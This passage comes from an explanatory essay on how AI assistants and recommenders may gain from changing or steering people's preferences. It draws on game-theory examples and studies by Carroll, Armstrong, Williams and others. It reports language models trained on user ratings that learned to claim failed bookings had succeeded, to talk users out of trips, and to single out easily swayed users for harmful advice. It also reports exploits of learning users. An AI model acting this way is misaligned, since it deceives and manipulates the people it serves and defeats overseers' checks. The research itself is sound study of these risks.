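| Tells all it knows to women who look ahead | 2.65 |

This approach makes the assistant less candid. "Try it" sounds like a prediction, but in five cases out of seven the assistant has none. If a woman asked whether it knew she would enjoy the class, it would have to be evasive, because an honest "no" would return her estimated chance of enjoying it to 0.3 and she would decline. Nor can the assistant say "try it" to every woman whose enjoyment it cannot predict. Its advice would then be right only 46 per cent of the time, and women who knew this would ignore it.

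In a crowd, the first person takes a risk for the others' benefit. Anyone who can take only one class gains 0.15 on average from a candid assistant and nothing from a selective one. In the learner's case, the same person takes the risk and benefits from it, which makes selective disclosure easier to defend.

The assistant could get the same result more candidly by explaining that the first class is a test of the other nine. This would fail only if the woman cared so little about the future that she valued each class at less than about 57 per cent of the one before. The trial would then not be worth it to her, and declining would be her considered choice. The studio could also make the first class cheaper, since a discount worth 0.4 to her would be enough. The case for selective disclosure is therefore strongest when a person would regret declining but neither an explanation nor a discount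 would persuade them.

### When she judges advice by its record

In these examples the woman knows the assistant's rule, but someone using a new app has to learn from experience how good its recommendations are. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study such a receiver over T rounds. The sender doesn't commit to its rule and can change it at any time. The receiver chooses how to respond to each message based on how earlier responses turned out. Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with U*, the most it could get from a receiver who knew the rule. In the pottery example, U* is 0.6.

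The sender can get close to U* with a single fixed rule. If the receiver's total regret over T rounds is Reg(T), the sender's average is at least

U* − (a constant) × √(Reg(T) / T)

Common learning methods have regret of order √T, so the shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/4), the square root of average regret per round. The square root arises because, under the studio's best rule, the woman does equally well whether she follows a recommendation or declines it. Lin and Chen work out an example with the same payoffs as the pottery class. If she may lose up to 0.01 a round through mistakes, the studio cannot count on more than about 0.455 sign-ups a round.

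In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) describe the sender's remedy as making its advice a little more honest. Here, the studio should recommend about 32 per cent of the classes she would dislike, instead of 43 per cent. She then gains about 0.08 a round by following the advice, which the studio has to allow because she responds unreliably.

A sender might instead build up trust and then exploit it. Suppose a studio offers a new course each week, and the woman follows its recommendations as long as her total gain from them is positive. If the studio were honest for the first 4/7 of the weeks and then recommended everything until her gains ran out, she would join in exactly 60 per cent of all weeks, the same as in the original example. Sign-ups cannot go much above that, because her losses can never exceed her gains by much and she enjoys at most 30 per cent of the courses.

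With three options, the sender can do much better. In Lin and Chen's example, each round is of type A or type B with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The receiver can choose L, which gains a tiny amount in A rounds and loses 1 in B rounds, or M, which loses 1 in A rounds and gains 1 in B rounds. Choosing neither gives 0. The sender gains only when the receiver chooses neither in a B round, which gives the sender 2. If the receiver chooses neither in an A round, the sender loses 2. A receiver who understood the messages would choose M whenever B was more likely than A, so U* is 0.

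The sender's scheme has two halves:

1. In the first half, it sends message 1 in A rounds and message 2 in B rounds. The receiver learns to answer message 1 with L and message 2 with M.
2. In the second half, it swaps the messages. L soon uses up its tiny gains after message 1, and M still has a terrible record there, so the receiver chooses neither. These are now B rounds, so the sender gets 2 each time. After message 2, the receiver goes on choosing M almost to the end, because its early gains take that long to disappear.

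The sender averages about half a point a round, while the receiver earns roughly nothing. The receiver would have earned about half a point a round if every message had been honest. The trick works on learners who judge each response by its total past results, including the many whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ordinary regret compares a learner's results only with those of the best single response to each message.

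A more demanding standard, swap regret, also protects the receiver. It looks at all the rounds in which they gave a particular response to a particular message, and asks whether another response would have been better in those rounds. In the example, every round in which the receiver chose neither after message 1 was a B round, where M would have earned 1, so swap regret is large. If total swap regret is SReg(T), the sender's average is at most

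U* + (a constant) × SReg(T) / T

With standard methods, this excess shrinks as 1/√T. Lin and Chen prove the limit even for a sender that knows the receiver's learning method and adjusts its rule every round, but they assume that the receiver has no private information. Nobody has shown that people keep swap regret low, though someone who gave recent rounds more weight would notice the swapped messages much sooner.

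People also tend to give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a person who moves only a fraction α of the way from their starting belief to the belief given by Bayes' rule. If the woman moves half the way, a recommendation must justify a belief of 0.7 to bring her to 0.5. The studio can then get only 43 per cent of women like her to join, and she gains 0.17 on average instead of nothing. Discounting advice protects her from the studio, and she loses nothing by it with her own assistant, since the plain truth would still bring her to 0.65. But if α were below about 0.29, even conclusive evidence would not persuade her to join.

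Pan and colleagues show that a sender can learn α while losing very little. The sender loses a little when a recommendation is more convincing than necessary, but loses the whole sign-up when it isn't convincing enough, so it should start with very convincing recommendations and weaken them in small steps. Its total regret over T rounds then grows only as log log T, compared with log T for a simple search that halves the range of possible values each time. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but raises log log T by only about a third. The studio could soon find out how sceptical the woman was, but in this model it couldn't make her less sceptical.

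### How much still gets through

An AI system whose aims differ from a person's may still tell them something useful. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a person who answers a list of yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each right answer. An AI system knows the answers, but its goal is to get as many yes answers as possible. They prove that if the system uses its best rule for what to tell the person, the person's average score is at most 1.5 times what they would get by guessing unaided.

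Suppose there are ten courses, and the woman has a 0.3 chance of enjoying each. Without help, she says no to all of them, which is the right choice for seven on average. If her tastes for the courses are unrelated, the studio's best rule still leaves her with seven right choices on average, because the studio can treat each course like the pottery class.

If her tastes are related, she may do better, but a step in the proof limits the gain. The studio could show her two lists of courses, the ones she would like and the ones liked by a woman drawn at random from those like her, without revealing which list is hers. She would be willing to join any course on either list, or 5.1 courses on average, so any rule the studio prefers must produce at least that many sign-ups. A right answer and a sign-up together count for at most 2 for a course she would enjoy and at most 1 for any other course,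 so her right answers and sign-ups add up to at most 10 + 3 = 13. She therefore averages at most 7.9 right answers, while an honest assistant would give her ten. The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos demonstrate is about 26 per cent, in an example with six related questions.

A sender may also earn money from people's time instead of their purchases. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, find that such a sender keeps people longest by giving them rare but highly informative signals. Until one arrives, people stay as uncertain as they were at the start. An app like this might tell the woman nothing useful about pottery on most days and then one day show her conclusively whether she likes it. She would learn what she liked, but much later than necessary.

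Even an assistant with good aims has to find out when its information helps. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose a method that estimates, for each case, how often people go wrong with and without a piece of extra information, such as a computer's prediction:

value of information = error rate without it − error rate with it

If people misjudge a certain kind of email 30 per cent of the time unaided and 20 per cent of the time with the prediction, the value of showing it is 0.1 and the assistant should show it. If the prediction raises their error rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the assistant should hide it. If it can show the prediction in only a limited number of cases, it should choose those with the highest positive values. Estimating these values requires data in which some people judged each case with the prediction and others judged it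 without. Mistakes in the estimates can make the policy worse than never showing the prediction, but only by a limited amount.

On benchmark datasets, this policy beat both showing the information every time and never showing it. In two user studies, it matched or beat letting people decide when to see the prediction, depending on the task. Giacchetta and colleagues suspect that the advantage varied because people were less likely to follow predictions that appeared automatically than ones they had asked for.

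Emails have right answers that researchers can check. For the woman and her pottery class, the right answer is whether she would have enjoyed it, and nobody can check that for women who never went. An assistant using this method would have to send some women to the class at random to learn whether its advice was keeping away women who would have enjoyed it.

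## Why might an assistant gain from preferences that are predictable or easy to satisfy?

The pottery studio's assistant could change only what the woman believed about the class. An assistant that can also affect what people enjoy can earn reward by doing that too.

Suppose a diner likes either the Italian restaurant or the Greek one, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely. It books one of them every Friday and earns 1 point whenever the diner is satisfied. If it never finds out which one they like, it averages 25 points over 50 Fridays. If it asks and the diner answers correctly, it earns all 50. But it also earns 50 if it talks the diner into liking the Greek restaurant and books that every week, so it gains the same 25 points from changing the preference as from learning it.

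If the diner doesn't yet know which restaurant they prefer, the assistant scores slightly higher by persuading them to prefer one. It could find out by booking one restaurant and switching if the diner dislikes it, but this loses half an evening on average and leaves 49.5 points. Talking the diner into a preference before the first Friday gives the full 50.

Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others. Suppose the Greek restaurant is full one Friday in five, so a diner who likes it can have only 40 good evenings out of 50. An assistant that asks will average 45 points, because half the diners like the Greek restaurant. An assistant that talks everyone into liking the Italian one still gets 50.

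In the original assistance game, an assistant gains nothing by making preferences more predictable or easier to satisfy, because θ is fixed before play begins. A diner whose θ favours the Greek restaurant gets no reward from the Italian one, however content they seem. The incentive arises when the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants at the time, or on signs of satisfaction such as clicks and ratings. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda make people compliant with those in power.

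### Keeping a learner from the alternative

The assistant doesn't have to persuade someone who is still learning what they want. Suppose the Italian restaurant suits the diner's mood on 60 per cent of Fridays and the Greek one on the other 40 per cent. A meal that suits their mood is worth 1 to them and any other meal is worth 0.5. The assistant can't see their mood and earns 1 each time they accept its suggestion.

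A diner who has eaten only at the Italian restaurant accepts it every week. Once they know the Greek restaurant too, they accept the Italian one when it suits their mood and otherwise go to the Greek one on their own. These are the totals over 50 Fridays.

| The diner knows | Suggestions accepted | Diner's enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Italian restaurant | 50 | 40 |
| Both restaurants | 30 | 50 |

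The assistant would lose 20 points by introducing the diner to the Greek restaurant, although the diner would gain 10. It avoids this loss by suggesting the Italian restaurant every week. An honest assistant that relied on the diner's past choices would make the same bookings.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked. A person can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and each soup needs three onions. Every soup is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ points for each onion they put in and 1 − θ for each soup they deliver. They come to like whichever job they do, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each delivery moves it halfway to 0.

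Suppose the person starts with θ = 0 and so cares only about deliveries. If the assistant's reward depends on these initial preferences, it gains from stopping the person from handling onions. A single onion would raise θ to 0.5, and the person might then spend time on onions, which are worth nothing under their initial preferences. The assistant would interfere even when adding the onion would raise the score.

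If the assistant's reward depends on the person's current preferences, the assistant gains from steering the person toward onions instead. Someone who loves onions can get 28 points per soup, compared with 26 for someone who loves deliveries, so the assistant blocks the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. In both cases, the assistant chooses which job the person tries because that job determines what they will like.

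### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

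The paper distinguishes three kinds of learning process:

- A process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the average result, meaning the reward function it expects to end up with.
- It is unriggable if the average result is the same whatever the agent does.
- It is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

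Which kind the child has depends on what they know about their parents.

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

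If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the parents may disagree. The child's goal then depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the parents determines that goal in advance.

Honest learning gives the child nothing to gain from steering. In an uninfluenceable process,

chance of ending up with a goal = sum over possible worlds of P(world) × P(goal | world)

The child's actions do not appear in this formula. Suppose the child thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the parents agree on banking, and that a career is worth something only if it is the right one. Choosing banking without asking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and asking first is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. Asking therefore adds 0.7, whichever parent the child asks. Under the same rule, the pottery student's later beliefs averaged to the one she started with.

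If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost a point under either goal, because 9 is still more than 1. Asking the mother would then be one point worse than asking the father under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

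### What the simulated child learned to do

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated child on a small grid. The child starts one step from money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step from a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A child who has asked nobody gives each goal half weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared this child with another whose goal was whatever the mother would say.

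| What the child knows | What the child learned to do | Reward by the child's own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the comparison child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Ask the father, then do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

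In the first case, the child walks to the mother to hear an answer they already know, because only hearing it makes banking their goal. In the second, the child avoids both parents, because an answer would leave them with a goal worth only 1. An assistant could have the same reason to cancel a trial evening if it expects the diner to come to love a restaurant that is hard to book, since it may do better while the diner is still undecided.

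An agent can also abuse an unriggable process. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The process is unriggable because the chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50 per cent whether or not it swaps. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. If it would normally win half its games, it now achieves its goal in nearly all of them.

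The diner's assistant could also toss a coin and talk the diner into whichever restaurant the coin picks. The diner would still have a one-half chance of ending up liking the Greek restaurant, as with honest learning, and the assistant would earn all 50 points. A test based only on averages would miss this, just as it missed the kitchen fitter who tossed a coin to choose a leading question.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the equivalent process may involve strange goals. For example, if each parent's answer is decided by a separate coin toss and both would say banker, the child's "true" goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The two processes lead to the same best behaviour, but it would be odd to describe that goal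 as something the child had discovered.

The researchers expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for assistants whose users are still finding out what they like, because those users need to be able to revise what they have told the assistant.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Unlike the child's case, where the agent's own goal changes, Carroll and colleagues' model has a person whose preferences change. In one of their examples, Bob's assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his usual views. Bob's rating of each action depends on his views at the time.

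| Bob's views | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| His usual ones | 10 | −100 |
| Those of a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the assistant tries to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of the action:

total = sum over t of R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)

Over H rounds, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories every time loses 100 in the first round and earns 100 in each later round, which totals 100H − 200. Doing nothing is better over two rounds (20 versus 0), but showing the theories is better over three (100 versus 30). The assistant's best policy is then to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though at the start he would have wanted it never to do so.

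Carroll and colleagues define an assistant as having an influence incentive if every one of its best policies makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if it did nothing. This definition includes changes that are only a side effect of pursuing something else.

Their theorem generalises Bob's case to longer horizons, where the horizon is the number of rounds the assistant plans for. It covers a person with two possible preferences in a finite world without chance events. The assistant can cause a change from one preference to the other, and the person cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, then every best policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The proof works because any reward lost in causing the change is lost only once, while the gain keeps adding up.

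Suppose a music app gets a reward of 1 a day from a user's present tastes and could get 1.1 a day from different ones, but changing the user's tastes would reduce its reward by 20 in total because the user would listen less. The extra 0.1 a day would make up for that loss after 200 days, so an app that planned a month ahead would leave the user's tastes alone, and one that planned a year ahead would change them. Even a tiny difference in how easy two tastes are to satisfy is enough to make the change worthwhile for the app if it plans far enough ahead.

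Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's ratings are accurate, concluding that turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best for him requires two further assumptions: that his ratings from before and after the change are on the same scale, and that adding them up is the right way to combine them. Bob could try to protect himself by rating the first exposure at −10,000, but the assistant would still make the switch once the horizon reached 113 rounds. Bob could also inflate his ratings after the change, and neither version of him would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

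The same numbers also fit a very different case, where an assistant nudges a tired woman to exercise and she is glad of it once she has more energy. So we can't tell from the arithmetic which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence also requires a baseline that the arithmetic doesn't supply, and that baseline may depend on a person's culture and stage of life.

Planning less far ahead does not always remove the incentive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses the headline, while one that looks further ahead does not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile for a recommender to encourage addictive habits, which take time to form.

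### Russell's conjecture

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that social media algorithms already change people's preferences. He wrote that an algorithm that aims to maximise clicks does best if it changes users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He argued that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm pushes people towards extremes, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage.

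Under the noisily optimal formula, a user with a β of 1 picks an article worth one unit more to them than another 73 per cent of the time. If a recommender could make the user's choices more predictable by raising β to 4, they would pick the better article 98 per cent of the time.

The post's writer accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences to make them more predictable, but doubts that current systems do. Changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would probably be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel may also make their clicks more predictable by giving them information, without changing their preferences. A comment under the same post adds that extreme content gets clicks immediately. Training might therefore favour extreme content even if it didn't make users more predictable,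 so the spread of such content is weak evidence for Russell's explanation.

Some evidence suggests that companies have built systems of the kind Russell had in mind. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. A reinforcement learning system has an incentive to influence users only if it plans far enough ahead to benefit from changing them, and it is unclear how far ahead Facebook's system planned.

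If the predictions of a working platform's recommender improve over time, it may have learned what its users like, its users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in convenient ways. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these explanations are difficult to separate. A recommender can also change people without gaining from it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a common type of algorithm that assumes fixed preferences, and treats the changes the algorithm causes in users as unintended side effects.

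Researchers could test the conjecture by randomly assigning users to a recommender that plans one click ahead or one that plans months ahead, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items. If the second group's clicks had become easier to predict, better selection of items could not be the reason. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

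### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the incentive on simulated users. Each user's taste was an angle on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, a user saw a selection of items and chose one according to a version of the noisily optimal formula. Users then shifted towards tastes that would be better satisfied by the content they expected to see. The researchers made β depend on taste, with peaks of 1 near 80 degrees and 4 near 270 degrees, so some tastes made users much more predictable than others.

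They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole sequence. The table gives the average total engagement, measured first by users' tastes at the time and then by two other standards.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Next step only | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
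| Tastes users would have developed from random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31 per cent more engagement by moving users' tastes far from where they started and into one small region. Judged by their initial tastes, the items users chose had slightly negative value. The recommender that looked one step ahead moved tastes in the same direction, but less far.

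The researchers say they chose the set-up so that a recommender would act on the incentive. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can lead a recommender to make people more predictable when it has the opportunity, but leaves open how often real platforms provide one.

### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings.

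In one setting, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip is easier to satisfy than one who wants a ticket the model can't provide.

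Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the trained model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. A filter can catch a false statement more easily than discouragement in the form of a question about the weather.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is unrealistic. But these users resemble people still learning what they want, because the model gained by influencing what an uncertain person experienced next.

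A model can learn to encourage harmful behaviour even if only a few users reward it. In simulated therapy conversations, 2 per cent of users were set up to give the model good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them to act harmfully, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change during training, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

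Williams and colleagues also trained models to plan up to ten steps ahead, which might be expected to strengthen the incentive, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that longer horizons make influence worse.

### Evidence from real people

Training on real people's ratings seems to produce a milder form of the same cycle. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on preferences made models flatter users more and seek relationships with them more, and both traits again received good ratings. The study's simulated users were more flattering, more relationship-seeking and more alike than the real people. Experiments with simulated users, such as those of Williams and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to how strong the effect would be outside the laboratory.

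A relationship-seeking model can also change what people want from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), repeated contact with such models led people to see AI more as a friend than as a tool and increased their demand for AI companionship. An AI system can easily satisfy that preference because it can provide companionship at any hour.

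Developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking model appeals to people most. The training therefore ignores that the person may want something different after a month. As in the clickbait example, a system that looks only one step ahead can change people's preferences without planning to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, but there is little evidence on how large the effects will become.

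## Can helping people discover a preference be told apart from changing it?

Someone who talks to an AI companion every day for a month and then wants more of its company may have found out that they like talking things over, or the companion may have created that desire. The rise in demand looks the same either way, and the person may not know which happened. Designers still need a way to tell the two apart, because a rule against changing what people want could also stop someone from finding out that they love a dish they had never tried.

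### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues compare how a person develops with how that person would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. They call this baseline the natural reward evolution and count any departure from it as influence.

Because θ covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes, almost any new experience can change it. Suppose a diner expects to dislike Ethiopian food and would never try it on their own, but the assistant books a table and the diner loves the meal. The diner's θ now differs from what it would have been without the assistant. Under the definition, any such change counts as influence, so the assistant has influenced the diner in the same sense as a manipulator would have. Carroll and colleagues don't think all influence is bad, and they point out that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

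An assistant can also influence someone by keeping their preferences from changing. If the diner would have tried the Greek restaurant and come to like it, an assistant that prevents this by booking Italian restaurants every Friday has influenced them, even though their tastes have not changed.

The comparison requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", and a restaurant-choosing app has no obvious way to do nothing. Without the app, the diner might have bought a guidebook or asked a sister, and might have developed different tastes in each case. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor. Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution wherever the baseline is hard to define.

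### One set of numbers, two verdicts

The numbers that describe Bob and the conspiracy theories also describe Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that might serve either of them and chooses its actions using only the possible states, the ratings and the rules by which one state leads to another. Because these are identical for Bob and Diana, the system must push both or leave both alone. They conclude that if Bob should be left alone and Diana should be nudged, every such system treats one of them wrongly. Not everyone will agree about Diana, since she may have good reason to want to rest.

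One could object that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as whether the assistant deceived anyone, and Carroll and colleagues accept that a full enough description would separate the cases. But an assistant learns ratings from people as they are at the time, and a converted Bob may rate conspiracy theories as highly as an energetic Diana rates exercise. Carroll and colleagues' model also lets people rate only what happens to them while they hold given preferences, so Bob has no direct way to record that he minds the conversion itself.

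### Four dividing lines

Suppose the diner eats out on ten Fridays. They rate an Italian meal at 5 and expect an Ethiopian one to be worth 2, but after one Ethiopian meal they would rate it at 9. If we add up the ratings they give at the time, booking the Ethiopian restaurant every week scores 83 (2 for the first meal and 9 for each of the others), while booking the Italian one scores 50. By the same method, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist also scores higher than leaving him as he is. Carroll and colleagues therefore examine other objectives, four of which try to distinguish good influence from bad.

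- **Initial preferences.** The assistant judges everything by what the person wanted at the start. Bob is safe, but ten Ethiopian meals are worth only 20 to the diner who has never had one, so the assistant never books any. If it meets Bob after his conversion, it keeps him converted, and pushes him back if he happens to recover.
- **Unaided preferences.** The assistant judges each moment by what the person would have wanted then without it. If a colleague would have taken the diner to the Ethiopian restaurant after the fifth Friday, the assistant books it from the sixth. If nobody would have, it never does.
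- **No influence.** The assistant satisfies current preferences as well as it can, but must leave θ to develop as it would have anyway. It can't introduce the diner to the restaurant before the colleague does. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves inaction as the only option.
- **Agreement of every version.** The assistant may act only if each version of the person that could come about likes the result at least as much as inaction. Bob's usual self objects to the theories. But the diner who has not tried Ethiopian food also objects to trying it once, because nine Italian meals and one Ethiopian meal score 47 and ten Italian meals score 50.

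All four protect Bob, but they make the diner miss a meal they would love, unless someone else introduces it. All four would also stop an assistant from arguing with a man who already believes a conspiracy theory and would keep believing it if left alone, because he would object.

An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes the four. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets started. His assistant could motivate him. Once he was living as a poet, he would hate it and rate each round of that life at −10.

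| Dividing line | Ethiopian food | Conspiracy theories | Derek's poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Never book it | Never show them | Make him a poet |
| Unaided preferences | Wait until someone else introduces it | Never show them | Make him a poet |
| No influence | Wait until someone else introduces it | Never show them | Leave him alone |
| Agreement of every version | Never book it | Never show them | Leave him alone |

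An assistant that judges by Derek's initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes. One that judges by his unaided preferences does the same, because an ambition he never tests never fades. Both rules are meant to respect what he already wants, yet they transform his life. The other two rules leave him with an ambition he will never try out. None of the four leads the assistant to suggest writing for a month with the option to stop, though that is how most people would find out whether they wanted to be poets. Even a month could be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that changes what a person values as well as what they know.

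### Taking beliefs out of the preference

The diner who refuses Ethiopian food is making a bad prediction, and their taste may not have changed. If θ contained only tastes, an Ethiopian meal would be worth 9 from the start, and the assistant could book one under all four lines. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to count a change in belief as a change in preference, and mention that one could judge every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This gives a sensible answer in both cases, because a diner with correct beliefs wants the Ethiopian meal and a Bob with correct beliefs has little interest in the theories.

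But someone has to decide which beliefs are correct. Bob's beliefs can be checked against outside evidence, while the diner's belief is about their own reaction, which nobody can check until they eat. If they came to like the food only after several visits, there may have been no fact on the first evening about whether they would like it. Beliefs and tastes also change together. Bob may have found friends and a sense of purpose among other believers, and might miss those even after he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues expect that nobody will fully separate beliefs from tastes in practice.

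### The preference that would have formed

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to remove the assistant's reason to steer, however it learns its goal. In their example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has nothing to gain from tampering. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour can write that goal itself. They would instead tell the agent to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

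In general, the designers pick a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever would have come out of following it:

P(goal | world) = sum over histories of P(history | default policy, world) × P(goal | history)

The agent's real actions do not appear in this formula, so the agent cannot rig the result. If the default policy is to do nothing, the diner's assistant ends up with the line based on unaided preferences, and the diner again misses out on the Ethiopian restaurant. But designers can choose a better default, such as booking each restaurant on the street five times, in random order and without comment, and then asking for the diner's favourite. An assistant that talked the diner into liking the Greek restaurant would gain nothing, because its score would depend on what the diner would have said after this trial. The assistant could run the trial, or skip it if it could already predict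 the answer.

This makes discovery possible, but the hard decision becomes which trial to use. If a diner's favourite depends on the order in which they visit the restaurants, the assistant's goal would be split between restaurants. The assistant also has to estimate the result of a trial that may never take place, and it could check its estimates only against the results of other people who went through one.

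Armstrong and colleagues warn that much has to be defined rigorously in advance. Even "asking a parent" needs an exact definition of "asking" and "parent", and a fair trial would also need one for "without comment". The goal also stays tied to the trial, so if the diner's tastes change for good reasons two years later, the assistant will go on serving the old ones. Letting people revise the process as it runs could avoid this, but would almost certainly make the process riggable again. The researchers leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

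### Does the preference last?

No formula separates discovering a preference from changing it, so one might look at how the preference develops afterwards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and ignore others, and that telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what caused the change. A gradual drift might come from someone working out what they think, in which case their later judgements deserve more weight.

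Whether a preference persists without the assistant is a natural but imperfect test, because manipulated judgements can persist too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a study of 53 people. They rated the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, under hidden instructions to lower any rating above five and raise any below it. Another chatbot discussed the rest neutrally.

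Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed after a neutral conversation, and people found the two chatbots equally convincing. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat a question. Teng and colleagues report extra checks that rule out this drift as the explanation, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

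Other shifts fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes with an AI thinking partner moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns, although the AI had no persuasive aim. The shift had receded by the next task. Even a brief shift can have lasting effects if someone acts on it before it fades, for example by resigning from a job.

Good reasons do not guarantee a lasting change either. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that, in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, talking to a model that argued against conspiracy theories about these events reduced belief in them. Some analyses found that belief in other conspiracy theories was also lower one to two months later, but others did not.

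### Does it survive disclosure?

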